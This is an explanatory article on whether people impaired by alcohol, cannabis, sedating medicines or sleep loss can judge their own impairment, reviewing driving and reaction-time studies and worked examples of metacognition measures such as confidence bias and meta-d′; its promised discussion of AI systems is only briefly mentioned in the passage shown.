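# Can the impaired judge their own impairment? Evidence from alcohol, drugs, sleep loss and lack of oxygen, and what it suggests for AI systems

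## What does it mean to misjudge one's own impairment?

Impairment is a measurable drop in performance below a person's or system's own normal level. Its causes in people include alcohol, cannabis, sedating medicines, lack of sleep and hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues that occurs at high altitude. Psychologists have measured such drops since the 1890s, when the first experiment on sleep deprivation was published. Fewer studies have examined what impaired people know about their own state. These studies deal with self-monitoring, which is how a person or system tracks its own errors and condition, and self-report, which is what it says about that condition. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began asking language models similar questions after deliberately damaging the models' computation.

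The practical question is whether someone who may be impaired can certify their own fitness. A driver leaving a party has to decide whether to take the car, and a doctor at the end of a night shift has to decide whether to see one more patient. Asking them if they are fit to do so is the easiest way to find out, but they have to answer with the same brain that the alcohol or lost sleep has affected. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, warns drivers that failing to recognise alcohol impairment is often itself a symptom of impairment.

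Some impairments do not affect the ability to judge them. Someone with a sprained ankle judges it with an unaffected brain and mostly gets it right. Even when the same organ both performs a task and judges the performance, only experiments can show whether the two abilities fail together, and by how much.

### Four abilities

The claim that tired or drunk people "do not know" how impaired they are can mean several things. A nurse working at four in the morning may notice that something has changed since the evening. She may be able to rank her better and worse moments, and so tell which of two doses she calculated while more alert. She may be able to estimate how much worse she is performing, for instance that she now makes twice as many mistakes. And she may act on that estimate by asking a colleague to check her work or by going home. Any of these abilities can fail while the others remain,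 and studies often mix them.

In the experiment described in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, participants predicted worse and worse results for themselves on a reaction-time test as they stayed awake longer, so they had noticed a decline. But in one of the two conditions, their predictions tracked their actual reaction times only weakly (a correlation of −0.35, negative because a longer time is a worse result). Their ratings after the test tracked reaction times somewhat better in that condition (−0.47), but not at all in the other.

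Noticing an impairment is also different from acting on it. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is keeping track of one's own thinking, from control, which is using that knowledge to change what one does. Of 278 bus drivers in *Risk Factors for Collisions and Near-Miss Incidents Caused by Drowsy Bus Drivers*, 37 had felt unwell at the wheel in the preceding month. Roughly a quarter of those 37 stopped driving, while about a third drove on despite noticing that they were unwell, some after a visit to the toilet. Many drivers were reluctant to tell the company when they felt sick, which has more to do with the employer than with self-knowledge.

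Clinicians who treat brain injuries made a similar division. The best-known scheme, which *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* credits to Crosson and colleagues, is a pyramid. The base is understanding that some function is impaired, the middle is recognizing a problem as it happens, and the top is anticipating future problems. The review *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* reports that how well patients catch their own errors as they happen does not correlate significantly with how well they know their deficits in general, and that the two depend on different brain systems. In the extreme case, anosognosia, brain damage leaves a patient unaware of a deficit. Anosognosia has since served as a model for experiments on AI systems.

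### BAC, the PVT and the KSS

Three measures recur throughout the research on people, and they measure quite different things: a dose, a performance and a feeling.

Blood alcohol concentration (BAC) measures the dose as the weight of alcohol in a fixed volume of blood. It is given here in grams per 100 ml, so 0.08 means 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml. Police and researchers measure it from a blood sample or estimate it from the breath. In the United States it is illegal to drive at 0.08 or above, and in Utah at 0.05 or above. NHTSA lists some loss of judgement at 0.02, along with a decline in the ability to do two things at once, and estimates that a driver at 0.08 is about four times as likely to crash as a sober driver. BAC is an external test, meaning that it does not depend on the subject's own judgement. But it does not measure how badly a particular person is performing, which can differ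 a good deal between two people at 0.08.

The psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) measures performance directly. The subject watches a display and presses a button as soon as a running millisecond counter appears. The standard form, which Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges describe in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*, lasts ten minutes, with random gaps of two to ten seconds between signals, and yields about 90 reaction times. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. People reach their normal level within one to three attempts, compared with 30 to 60 for a common symbol-matching test, so researchers can repeat the PVT many times without mistaking practice for recovery. Lapse counts from different versions are not comparable. The three-minute version in *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients*, for example, counts any response of 355 milliseconds or longer as a lapse.

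The PVT also shows why tired people might find it hard to judge their own state. Sleep loss makes performance uneven. Dorrian and colleagues print the record of one volunteer over 84 hours without sleep. Twelve hours in, the reaction times were fast and regular, but by the end some responses took more than eight seconds. Early researchers had found that sleepless people could still work at close to their best between such lapses. Later work showed that even the fastest responses slow down, but performance still fluctuates, so people who judge themselves by a good minute will overestimate how well they are doing.

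On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), people rate how sleepy they feel from 1 (extremely alert) through 5 (neither alert nor sleepy) to 9 (fighting sleep and unable to keep awake). Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, recalls that he and his colleagues wanted a top step that everyone would recognise from experience. He regards ratings above 7 as dangerous. In one road experiment, a rating of 9 was associated with a 25% risk of crossing a lane marking within the next five minutes. But the rating includes no estimate of performance, so a driver who answers "8" has noticed that he is sleepy but hasn't said how much slower he now brakes. According to *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, ratings correlated moderately (0.56) with reaction times, lapses and brain activity in an early study of 16 women.

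### Confidence bias and confidence sensitivity

Confidence bias is the gap between how well someone thinks they perform overall and how well they actually do. Confidence sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from wrong ones. To illustrate both, suppose a person answers 100 questions sober and 100 impaired, and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure".

| | Sober | Impaired |
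|---|---|---|
| Right, sure | 81 | 60 |
| Right, unsure | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong, sure | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong, unsure | 7 | 10 |

To calculate the bias, we count each "sure" as a claim that the answer is right. When sober, the person claims 84 right answers and gets 90, so the bias is −6 points, a slight underconfidence. When impaired, the person claims 80 and gets 70, an overconfidence of 10 points. The number claimed fell by only 4, while the number right fell by 20. In terms of the four abilities, this person may have noticed a change but has badly underestimated its size.

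Sensitivity takes two proportions. The hit rate is the share of right answers marked "sure", which is 81/90 = 0.90 sober and 60/70 = 0.857 impaired. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers marked "sure", 3/10 = 0.30 sober and 20/30 = 0.667 impaired. The function z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, proportions above one half give positive values and proportions below it negative ones. Sensitivity is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate):

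- Sober: 1.282 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.81
- Impaired: 1.068 − 0.431 ≈ 0.64

A value of 0 would mean that the person was no more likely to say "sure" when right than when wrong. Someone relying on this person's "sure" answers would find 96% of them right when the person is sober and 75% right when the person is impaired.

Bias and sensitivity can vary independently. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) imagine a woman who gets 60% of a quiz right, and who gives each of her right answers a 90% chance of being correct and each of her errors 80%. She is far too confident, yet her ratings separate right from wrong perfectly. Someone else might say "sure" exactly as often as they are right, but at random, so the word does not indicate which answers are correct. Researchers who collect only one overall rating cannot tell these people apart. Fleming and Lau point out that if the rating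 is too high, the person may be reluctant to mark themselves down or unable to notice their errors.

The fall from 1.81 to 0.64 does not by itself show damage to self-monitoring, because sensitivity also falls whenever the task gets harder for the person. If someone is purely guessing between two options, half the answers will be right by luck, and the person has no way to tell which ones. Sensitivity must then be zero, however good the self-monitoring is. When people do better than guessing, they can still judge their answers less well if the task is harder, because weaker evidence for an answer is also weaker evidence about whether it is right.

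The usual correction compares the person with an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind an answer when rating confidence in it. Researchers first measure d′ ("d prime"), which is how well the person tells the two kinds of item apart, again in standard deviations. For an ideal observer, d′ determines how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can therefore calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if the person used all the evidence when rating confidence, and 0.7 if 30% of it was lost.

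In the invented example, the correction changes the conclusion. If every question has two equally common answers, and the person's errors and "sure" ratings fall evenly on both, then d′ is twice the z-score of the share of correct answers, or about 2.56 sober and 1.05 impaired. The confidence ratings give a meta-d′ of about 3.13 sober and 1.28 impaired. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is about 1.2 in both states. (A value above 1 means that the person had some further information, such as noticing a slip just after pressing the key.) The drop in task performance therefore accounts for the whole fall in sensitivity, and self-monitoring is as good as before relative to task performance. The impaired person is still overconfident, however, and one in four of their "sure" answers is wrong.

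All of these measures have flaws. The simple z formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau reject that assumption for confidence data, and as a result the score shifts somewhat with how readily a person says "sure". *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large existing data sets. Scores on the uncorrected measures rose steeply as the task became easier. The ratio meta-d′/d′ fell only slightly, which means it overcorrects a little. The ratio also varies from day to day. Even with 400 trials a day, the agreement between days was only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is tolerable for comparing groups but poor for judging an individual driver.

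### The unimpaired baseline

Every study of whether people misjudge their own impairment must compare self-assessments with measured performance in both the impaired and unimpaired states. An experimenter who saw only the right-hand column of the table would find that the person was ten points overconfident after drinking. This wouldn't show that drinking caused the overconfidence, because the same person might be ten points overconfident when sober.

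Researchers can compare impaired and unimpaired self-judgement in two ways. One is to test the same people in both states, as in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, in which 30 people drove rested, short of sleep and after alcohol. The other is to use a control group. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) kept 91 people awake for a night and let another 91 sleep. The rested group also judged itself poorly, so without that group the sleepless group's poor judgement could have been wrongly attributed to sleep loss. Testing the same people twice shows how each individual changes, but practice in the first test can affect results in the second. A control group avoids this problem but shows only differences between groups, which Sundelin and colleagues list among the limits of their design.

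Even with a baseline, it may be unclear what standard people use when they rate themselves. Sleep-deprived participants may rate the same test result as terrible by their usual standard or decent after a bad night, and both ratings would be honest. Sundelin and colleagues could not tell which comparison their participants were making, so they ran the analysis twice, once ranking each person against everybody and once against only those in the same sleep condition. The two analyses agreed closely.

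## Can drinkers tell how drunk they are?

Researchers ask drinkers to estimate their BAC, which a breathalyser can check in a minute, or how well they could drive, which takes a simulator or a reaction test to check. A drinker can be wrong about one and right about the other. For example, someone may guess a BAC of 0.05 when it is 0.09 and still know that they shouldn't drive. Most studies have asked for BAC, which is easier to check and is what drink-driving laws limit.

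### Guessing a BAC

Rossheim, Barry and colleagues (2017), in *Factors Associated with Self-Estimated Breath Alcohol Concentration Among Bar Patrons*, interviewed and breath-tested 510 people as they left bars near two large universities, one in Florida and one in Texas. Of the 321 who were at or above the legal limit of 0.08, 21.2% believed they were below it. The drunkest patrons underestimated their breath alcohol the most. The odds of recognising that they were over the limit were about a quarter as high for patrons under 26 as for older patrons. Patrons who felt drunker were more likely to realise they were over.

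Cameron, Roskruge and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement of Breath Alcohol Concentration Levels Among Pedestrians in the Night-Time Economy*, approached every seventh pedestrian at a busy junction in a New Zealand university town over five nights in late 2014. They reminded each person of the legal limit, asked them to guess their alcohol level and then gave them a breath test. The 242 drinkers in the final sample overestimated their level on average, guessing about 0.076 when the measured average was about 0.064. (New Zealand police measure alcohol in the breath. The figures here are blood-alcohol equivalents, with the breath limit of 250 micrograms per litre treated as equal to the blood limit of 0.05.) People below about 0.10 tended to guess too high, while those above it tended to guess too low.

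The most quoted figures come from a German trial, reported in *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE* (Köchling, Geis and colleagues, 2021). The researchers served beer and wine to 90 volunteers on two days and asked them to come forward when they thought they had reached 0.05, the German driving limit. Of those who said they had reached it, 39% were already over the limit on the first day and 53% on the second.

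These percentages exaggerate how badly the volunteers judged their BAC, because someone who guesses without any bias will be over the limit about half the time when they say "now". On the first day the volunteers came forward slightly early, at 0.005 below the limit on average. On the second day their average error was zero, so a larger share of them were over the limit even though their guesses were more accurate. Those over the limit were not far over, with a mean BAC of 0.062 on the first day and 0.059 on the second. But individual errors varied enough to be a problem for drivers. Their standard deviation was 0.013 to 0.015, so a person who wanted to be about 90% sure of staying legal would have to stop drinking at what felt like 0.03. These were also favourable conditions, in which people were concentrating on their BAC and took a breath test every hour or so.

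Owners of pocket breathalysers guessed much less accurately. In *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration*, Aschbacher, Hendershot and colleagues (2021) analysed 443,262 readings from 26,646 users of a phone app that invites them to guess their level before it displays the reading. The guesses were too low by 0.037 on average. A statistical model using only the guess correctly classified 31% of the readings at or above 0.08 and 93% of those below. Users could skip the guess, which may have lowered the 31% figure. Feedback helped a little, but the guesses improved by less than 0.01 over the first five sessions, mostly after the first. Buyers of breathalysers are not typical drinkers, however, and nobody supervised the tests.

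In all of these studies except the German one, people chose how much to drink. Love and Larue (2026), in *Metacognitive judgments of alcohol-related intoxication and impairment*, instead randomly assigned 160 drivers to doses that would bring them to a BAC of about 0.025, 0.055 or 0.085, and did not tell them which. The low group overestimated how many standard drinks they had consumed, the middle group came closest and the high group underestimated. But when participants estimated their BAC rather than their number of drinks, they tended to overestimate it.

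### Regression to the mean

In most of this research, light drinkers guess too high and heavy drinkers guess too low. The same pattern would appear if people simply had a rough idea of their BAC, so it does not by itself show that alcohol destroys the ability to judge how drunk one is. When two sets of numbers are about equally spread out and agree only in part, the people at the extremes of one set will on average be closer to the middle of the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

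Cameron and colleagues published enough figures to work it out. The guesses and the true BACs correlated at 0.64, and both had a standard deviation of about 0.048. The slope of the straight line that best predicts guesses from true BACs is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so here it is also about 0.64. The line must pass through the two averages, 0.064 and 0.076, which gives:

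guess ≈ 0.035 + 0.64 × true BAC

On this line, guess and truth are equal at just under 0.10, the same crossover that the researchers reported. The crossover therefore adds nothing to the averages, the spreads and the correlation. One can also turn the calculation round and predict the true BAC from the guess:

true BAC ≈ 0.015 + 0.64 × guess

By this line, people who guessed 0.12 were really at about 0.092, and people who guessed 0.02 were at about 0.028. Those who thought they were very drunk had overestimated, and those who thought they were nearly sober had underestimated. Results from the same 242 people therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one sorts them by breath test or by guess.

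In New Zealand, the BAC at which drinkers switched from overestimating to underestimating moved with their group's average. Men averaged 0.071 and switched at 0.103, while women averaged 0.048 and switched at 0.079. If alcohol started to ruin people's judgement at a certain BAC, the switch should come at about the same BAC in every group. There is also a floor effect at low BACs, because nobody can guess less than zero and a nearly sober person therefore has little room to err except by overestimating.

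Köchling and colleagues present as a main finding that drinkers underestimate their BAC by more as it rises, but part of this pattern results from their method. They plotted the error (true BAC minus the guess) against the true BAC. If a volunteer guesses 0.05 every time, the error grows by 0.01 with each 0.01 rise in true BAC. Enough volunteers guessed 0.05 to leave visible diagonal stripes on the chart.

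Regression to the mean cannot explain an average error, such as the 0.037 by which the breathalyser owners guessed too low. Love and Larue's random assignment also rules out the simplest version of it, in which the extreme groups contain people who are there partly by chance. But their participants may still have hedged. People who cannot tell how much alcohol is in the glass do well to guess a middling number of drinks, which would make the low group guess too high and the high group too low even if their judgement were intact. Hedging could also explain the result of an older laboratory study, *Impairment of cognition, risk-taking, and self-perception by alcohol*, in which people at 0.12 or 0.16 underestimated how much they had drunk.

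A plateau in how drunk people feel would be better evidence of damaged judgement. According to the review *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, the feeling of intoxication levels off at a BAC of around 0.10 to 0.15 while the BAC keeps rising, which a straight regression line does not predict. This is not conclusive, because a rating scale with a fixed top can also flatten ratings.

Nearly all of this work lacks an unimpaired baseline, though one simulator experiment comes close to providing one. Forty drivers estimated their BAC once after alcohol and once after a placebo drink that smelled of alcohol. On average they guessed 0.085 after alcohol, when the true figure was 0.071, and 0.037 after the placebo, when it was zero. Their average guess was therefore further off when they were sober. The placebo was meant to mislead them, but the result shows how much of a BAC estimate can come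 from what people believe they have drunk.

Most of the pattern of over- and underestimates is what we would expect from anyone who knows their BAC only roughly, drunk or not. The underestimates are real, but they matter less for the decision to drive than they seem to. By the line fitted to the New Zealand data, the average person at 0.15 would guess about 0.13, and both figures are far above any driving limit. The greater danger comes from people whose guesses are far from the line. Guesses scattered around it with a standard deviation of about 0.037. If those errors follow a bell curve, about one person in six at 0.08 would guess below 0.05.

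### Acute tolerance

The BAC climbs for up to an hour or so after a quick round of drinks and then takes several hours to come down. Everyone who drinks therefore passes through most BACs twice:

```
BAC
0.10  |           *  *
      |        *        *   *
0.067 |- - - A - - - - - - - - - B - - - - -
      |    *                         *
      |  *                               *
0.00  |*_____________________________________*__
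       drinking     peak                   time
```

Blood alcohol is the same at A and B, but alcohol has a weaker effect at B. This is called acute tolerance, or the Mellanby effect. It is dangerous when people's feeling of drunkenness fades faster than their driving recovers. If both recovered equally, it would do no harm, because people who felt fitter to drive at B would be fitter.

Amlung and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of acute alcohol tolerance on perceptions of danger*, tested whether drinkers judge the danger of driving differently as their blood alcohol rises and falls. They randomly gave 56 people either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a peak blood alcohol concentration of 0.10. They asked participants how dangerous it would be to drive and how willing they were to do it, once when the drinkers were at about 0.067 on the way up and again at the same level on the way down.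 The drinkers considered driving less dangerous and were more willing to drive on the way down than on the way up. Those whose sense of danger had dropped furthest were the most willing.

Love and Larue found a similar pattern when comparing groups. The high-dose group had more alcohol in their blood on average while their BAC was falling than the middle group had while theirs was rising, yet they rated their driving ability higher and gave lower BAC estimates. Participants' BAC estimates also became more accurate as their BAC fell, but this doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge. They had started by guessing too high, so a fading feeling of drunkenness would have brought their guesses closer to the truth anyway.

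Whether the lower sense of danger is a mistake depends on how well people can drive at B. In *Naturalistic drinking and driving*, Charlton and Starkey tested this in conditions closer to an evening out. Their 44 participants drank in groups of three. The journal version, *Driving While Drinking*, reports that each group typically had one person on placebo, one aiming for 0.05 and one aiming for 0.08. They reached their target gradually, stayed there for an hour and took cognitive and simulated driving tests over about four hours. The placebo drinkers' ratings of their own intoxication rose strongly. The researchers found no acute tolerance in performance, and some skills were worse on the falling limb than at the same BAC on the rising limb, which they call "acute protracted error". Tiredness after four hours of drinking and testing may have contributed, but people driving home after an evening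 of drinking are often tired too.

The evidence on performance is mixed, because different skills recover at different rates. In one series of laboratory experiments, psychomotor skill and the feeling of intoxication both showed acute tolerance, but the ability to hold back a response did not. This is a bad combination for a driver, who would feel less drunk and react better but still be impulsive.

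Motoi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between self-reported intoxication and psychomotor vigilance task performance after alcohol intake*, gave 93 young adults a moderate dose of vodka and tested them on the PVT for 100 minutes. From 40 minutes onwards, participants felt less drunk as their breath alcohol fell. At 100 minutes, their average reading was below Japan's legal limit (roughly 0.03), but they still had more lapses (responses of 355 milliseconds or slower in this version of the test) than before drinking. Breath alcohol at that point still predicted how drunk they felt, but not how often they lapsed. The experiment had no placebo group, so some of the late lapses may have come from fatigue or boredom.

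### Judging the driving itself

Drinkers who are asked to rate their driving, rather than estimate their BAC, do take the alcohol into account to some extent. In Love and Larue's trial, the groups that had more alcohol rated their driving ability lower. Cameron and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which drinkers estimated their impairment more accurately than their BAC.

Other experiments found that drivers missed a real decline. Seventeen young Australians each drove a simulated highway for an hour on three occasions, once after a placebo and twice after vodka, which brought their blood alcohol to about 0.04 and 0.07. At 0.07 they weaved more within their lane, and the standard deviation of the car's position was about 4 cm greater than after the placebo. Yet they rated their driving just as highly after all three drives. With only 17 people, the researchers could easily have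 missed a small loss of confidence, but probably not a large one. In an earlier experiment, drivers at 0.08 to 0.09 recognised that they were driving badly until the researchers gave them a second task to do at the same time. If that holds generally, drivers will judge themselves worst in heavy traffic or when passengers are talking.

When deciding whether to drive, drinkers seem to rely more on their estimated BAC, which they cannot perceive directly, than on their sense of how well they would drive. Love and Larue asked participants whether they would drive. Participants' estimated BAC and their confidence in that estimate predicted their answers, but how impaired they thought their driving was did not. A driver who feels unsteady but estimates a BAC of 0.04 might therefore still drive.

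*Perceived driving safety and estimated blood alcohol concentration (BAC)* looks at the morning after drinking among young Australians at a music festival. Only one in five of those who intended to drive felt completely safe to do so. The rest had doubts but still meant to drive. After seeing a breathalyser reading, 41% of participants changed their intention. In New Zealand, none of the drinkers whom Cameron and colleagues interviewed planned to drive home. The interviews took place just before or just after the country lowered its limit, and several people said the change had left them unsure whether they were legal and had put them off driving. The researchers conclude that not knowing one's BAC can be an advantage. That seems right for people who respond to doubt by not driving, though people are likely to describe more cautious plans to an interviewer than to a friend.

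### Drinkers who feel less drunk than others

People with the same BAC differ in how drunk they think they are, and these differences are linked to how they behave. The 40 drivers in the placebo experiment also drove through simulated city traffic, with cash for finishing quickly and a small fine for each crash. After alcohol, those who gave low estimates relative to their true BAC came closest to hitting other cars. Their estimation error accounted for 30% of the variation in how close they came, while their true BAC accounted for hardly any. On a separate country road, where drivers only had to stay in lane, the error made no difference. These results fit the idea that people who believe they are fairly sober accept more risk.

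The link between low estimates and risky driving does not prove that underestimating one's drunkenness causes the risky driving. Drivers who gave lower estimates after the placebo also drove more riskily after it (a correlation of 0.44), when there was no alcohol to misjudge. Daring people may both give low estimates and drive riskily, in which case correcting their estimates would not make them drive more carefully.

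Students who binge, meaning that they regularly drink a lot in one sitting, tend to overrate their ability to drive after drinking. In an experiment by Marczinski and colleagues, summarised by the ATTC Network, 24 binge drinkers and 16 other students used a driving simulator after alcohol and after a placebo. Both groups drove very poorly after alcohol, but the binge drinkers rated their ability to drive higher than the other students did. In a second experiment, with 28 students, the binge drinkers felt less intoxicated and became more willing to drive when their blood alcohol was falling than when it was rising. The other students showed no such change. In another simulator study, alcohol impaired drivers convicted of drink-driving as much as drivers with a clean record, but the convicted drivers reported more ability and more willingness to drive.

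Work by Motoi and colleagues suggests that the effect is not confined to extremes. They scored volunteers' ordinary drinking habits with a short questionnaire. At the same breath alcohol reading, volunteers felt 4.5 points less drunk on a 100-point scale for each additional point on the questionnaire. That is about as much as the feeling fades in 20 minutes of sobering up. Volunteers with higher scores tended to have fewer lapses, but the difference was not statistically significant, so experience may have a small benefit.

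People who drink more clearly do tolerate alcohol better. Didier, Vena and colleagues (2023), in *Holding your liquor*, compared 86 light drinkers, 208 heavy drinkers and 103 people with alcohol use disorder, most of whom had a severe form. After a dose that raised their BAC to about 0.09, the two heavier-drinking groups felt less impaired than the light drinkers, and they were right. They slowed down less on tests of fitting pegs into holes and matching symbols to numbers, and they recovered sooner. Didier and colleagues also read the binge-drinking experiments as showing some real tolerance in the simulator. A heavy drinker who claims to be less affected than a friend at the same BAC may be telling the truth.

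That tolerance, built up over years of drinking, had limits. When 60 of the participants with alcohol use disorder came back for a larger dose, which raised their BAC to about 0.13, their impairment more than doubled and exceeded that of the light drinkers at 0.09. People with their drinking habits often reach a BAC of 0.13 on a night out.

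## Do cannabis and medicines mislead their users in the same way?

Cannabis and sedating medicines also affect how people judge their own condition, but not always in the same direction. In one road test, cannabis users thought they had driven worse than usual, while the instructor beside them saw no difference. People who took a sleeping pill the night before may feel normal but drive badly. The error can reverse in the hours after a single dose, because the feeling of being drugged and the impairment wear off at different speeds.

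### Deciding when to drive after cannabis

In *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety* (2022), Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues randomly assigned 191 regular cannabis users to smoke a cigarette containing 5.9% THC (the main intoxicating compound in cannabis), 13.4% THC or almost none. Participants had ten minutes to smoke as they would at home to get high. They drove a simulated route of about 25 minutes once before smoking and four times afterwards. Their driving score combined swerving, unsteady speed, and how well they followed a car that kept changing speed and responded to a tablet while driving. Before each drive after smoking, they said whether they would drive in their current state.

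The two strengths affected driving about equally, so the researchers combined them. The middle column below gives the decline in driving relative to the placebo group, in standard deviations.

| Time after smoking | Decline in driving | Cannabis smokers willing to drive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.59 | 47.5% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.55 | 68.6% |
| 3 hours 30 minutes | 0.29 (not statistically significant) | 90% |
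| 4 hours 30 minutes | −0.03 | 93.2% |

Between the first two drives, the share of participants willing to drive rose by 21 percentage points, although their driving had hardly improved. Even after the second drive, the cannabis group rated its driving no worse than the placebo group rated its own, though it still believed that the drug had had some effect.

Half an hour after smoking, 46% of the cannabis smokers counted as impaired, meaning that their driving had worsened more than that of about 85% of the placebo group. At that point 52.5% of the smokers said they would not drive, so the group as a whole was about as cautious as it should have been, though those who would not drive were not necessarily the impaired ones. At 90 minutes, only 31% said they would not drive. If about 46% were still impaired, at least one smoker in seven was both impaired and willing to drive.

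By four and a half hours the error had reversed. The cannabis group was driving normally again but still rated itself more impaired than the placebo group did. Some of this difference may have come from participants' belief that they had taken the drug, rather than from how they felt, since 92% of the cannabis group had correctly guessed that they had smoked real cannabis.

Cannabis users seem to be better at telling a strong dose from a weak one. In *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, Brands, Zaweel and colleagues (2026) analysed 35 regular users who each smoked placebo and cannabis with 6.25%, 12.5% and 22% THC on separate days. Weaving, again measured as the standard deviation of the car's position, rose by 2.8 cm after the weakest cannabis, 2.9 cm after the medium and 4.1 cm after the strongest, about as much as at a BAC of 0.08. On a scale from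 0 to 5, participants rated their own driving skill about half a point lower after either of the weaker kinds and a full point lower after the strongest. They were also less willing to drive. Average speed, the main measure chosen in advance, did not change. Participants noticed the impairment and correctly rated it as worst after the strongest cannabis, but there is no way to tell whether a one-point drop on this scale accurately reflects 4 cm of extra weaving.

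### Do cannabis users overrate their impairment?

Road tests in the Netherlands in the early 1990s had suggested that cannabis users judge their own driving too harshly. Sixteen cannabis users and sixteen drinkers drove through Maastricht in daylight traffic, once after their usual drug and once after a placebo. After alcohol, the drinkers had a BAC of about 0.04. According to the driving instructor, alcohol made people drive worse and cannabis did not. The drinkers noticed no change in their driving, while the cannabis users thought they had driven worse and reported making more effort.

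The cannabis dose in that test was a low 100 micrograms of THC per kilogram of body weight. An earlier group of users who could smoke until they were satisfied took about 300. When that group later drove on a closed highway after doses of up to 300, they weaved almost as badly after two hours as at the start, though they already felt less high. But in simple laboratory tests, the same people recovered before the high wore off. So whether the high outlasts the impairment depends on the task, even for the same drug and the same people.

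The researchers' explanation is that experienced drivers keep their lane automatically, so trying harder does little to reduce weaving. Following another car or driving through a city takes more deliberate control, so a driver who feels impaired can partly compensate. On a highway with other traffic, cannabis users left 8 metres more room behind the car in front after the lowest dose, 6 after the middle one and only 2 after the highest. Everyone had received the doses in rising order for safety, and the researchers think people were most careful the first time, so their caution depended more on how unfamiliar the situation was than on how much they had smoked.

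In *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* (2025), medical cannabis users also compensated selectively. After taking THC by mouth, they preferred a longer following distance but did not wait longer for a safe gap in traffic.

### Feeling intoxicated on two drugs

The Dutch programme went on to test cannabis and alcohol in the same people, which allows a comparison of how impaired they were when they felt equally intoxicated on each drug. Robbe and O'Hanlon (1999), in *Marijuana, Alcohol and Actual Driving Performance*, had eighteen students drive on a highway on six evenings, each after a different combination of alcohol, cannabis and placebos. Before driving, the students rated, as a percentage, how intoxicated they felt.

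| Condition | Felt intoxication | Extra weaving compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 8% | – |
| Cannabis, 100 µg/kg | 29% | 2.7 cm |
| Cannabis, 200 µg/kg | 37% | 3.5 cm |
| Alcohol (BAC about 0.04) | 45% | 2.2 cm |
| Alcohol and cannabis, 100 µg/kg | 53% | 5.3 cm |
| Alcohol and cannabis, 200 µg/kg | 63% | 8.5 cm |

Students felt more intoxicated after alcohol alone than after either dose of cannabis alone, but they weaved less. Drivers who had learned from drinking how intoxicated they could feel and still drive safely, and who applied the same limit to cannabis, would have been more impaired than they realised. The comparison is not exact, because the students' BAC may still have been above 0.04 when they rated their intoxication. Students felt more intoxicated and weaved more as the cannabis dose rose, whether or not they had also drunk alcohol.

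People judge their impairment by feelings such as intoxication or drowsiness, but equally strong feelings can accompany different losses of performance with different drugs. The feeling also need not fade at the same rate as the impairment. By the end of the evening, the students felt about half as intoxicated as at the start, much as drinkers feel less intoxicated when their BAC is falling. They weaved slightly more on their second run than on their first, yet both they and the instructors thought they had driven better on the second.

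Instructors gave the drivers lower marks than the drivers gave themselves. The gap was not reliably wider after the drugs than after placebo, so it is weak evidence that either drug made people overconfident. But on the second lane-keeping run after alcohol and the higher cannabis dose, the instructors failed 12 of the 18 drivers, while only 6 drivers failed themselves. On the same run after placebo, the instructors failed one driver and no driver failed themselves. One woman, who had taken alcohol and the lower cannabis dose, overtook the other test car without recognising it and pulled in between it and the car it was following. She was visibly surprised when the instructor pointed out her mistake.

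### Antihistamines and benzodiazepines

People taking medicines usually watch for drowsiness, which the labels warn about. *Effects of Fexofenadine, Diphenhydramine, and Alcohol on Driving Performance* (Weiler, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2000) tested how well drowsiness indicates impairment from diphenhydramine, an antihistamine found in many allergy, cold and sleep remedies. Forty people with hay fever drove a simulator for an hour in four weekly sessions, after taking 50 mg of diphenhydramine, the newer antihistamine fexofenadine, enough alcohol for a BAC of about 0.10, or a placebo.

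Overall, drivers performed worst after diphenhydramine, even worse than after alcohol. Their drowsiness ratings did not predict how closely they matched the changing speed of a car ahead, which was the main measure. The ratings were only weakly related to unsteady steering, drifting over the centre line and how close drivers came to the car in front. Weiler and colleagues conclude that drivers cannot use drowsiness to decide when they should not drive.

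Diphenhydramine users may well have felt drowsier than after the placebo, which would be a good reason not to drive, and still have been unable to tell from that feeling how badly they were driving. The drowsiness ratings also didn't measure how well people thought they were driving. Drivers can also be misled by how well they seem to be driving. After alcohol, they followed the car ahead well but took 2.21 seconds to react when a vehicle suddenly blocked their lane, compared with 1.95 seconds after fexofenadine. A driver who was keeping up with traffic would have had no sign of the slower reaction until something went wrong. People with hay fever can avoid the problem by taking fexofenadine, since people drove about as well after it as after the placebo.

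Benzodiazepines, sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia, can impair driving more than any of the cannabis doses above. Robbe and O'Hanlon cite road tests in which anxious patients had taken one of these drugs for a week. Their weaving increased by 7 cm on diazepam (Valium) and by 10 cm on lorazepam (Ativan), more than twice the increase at a BAC of 0.08.

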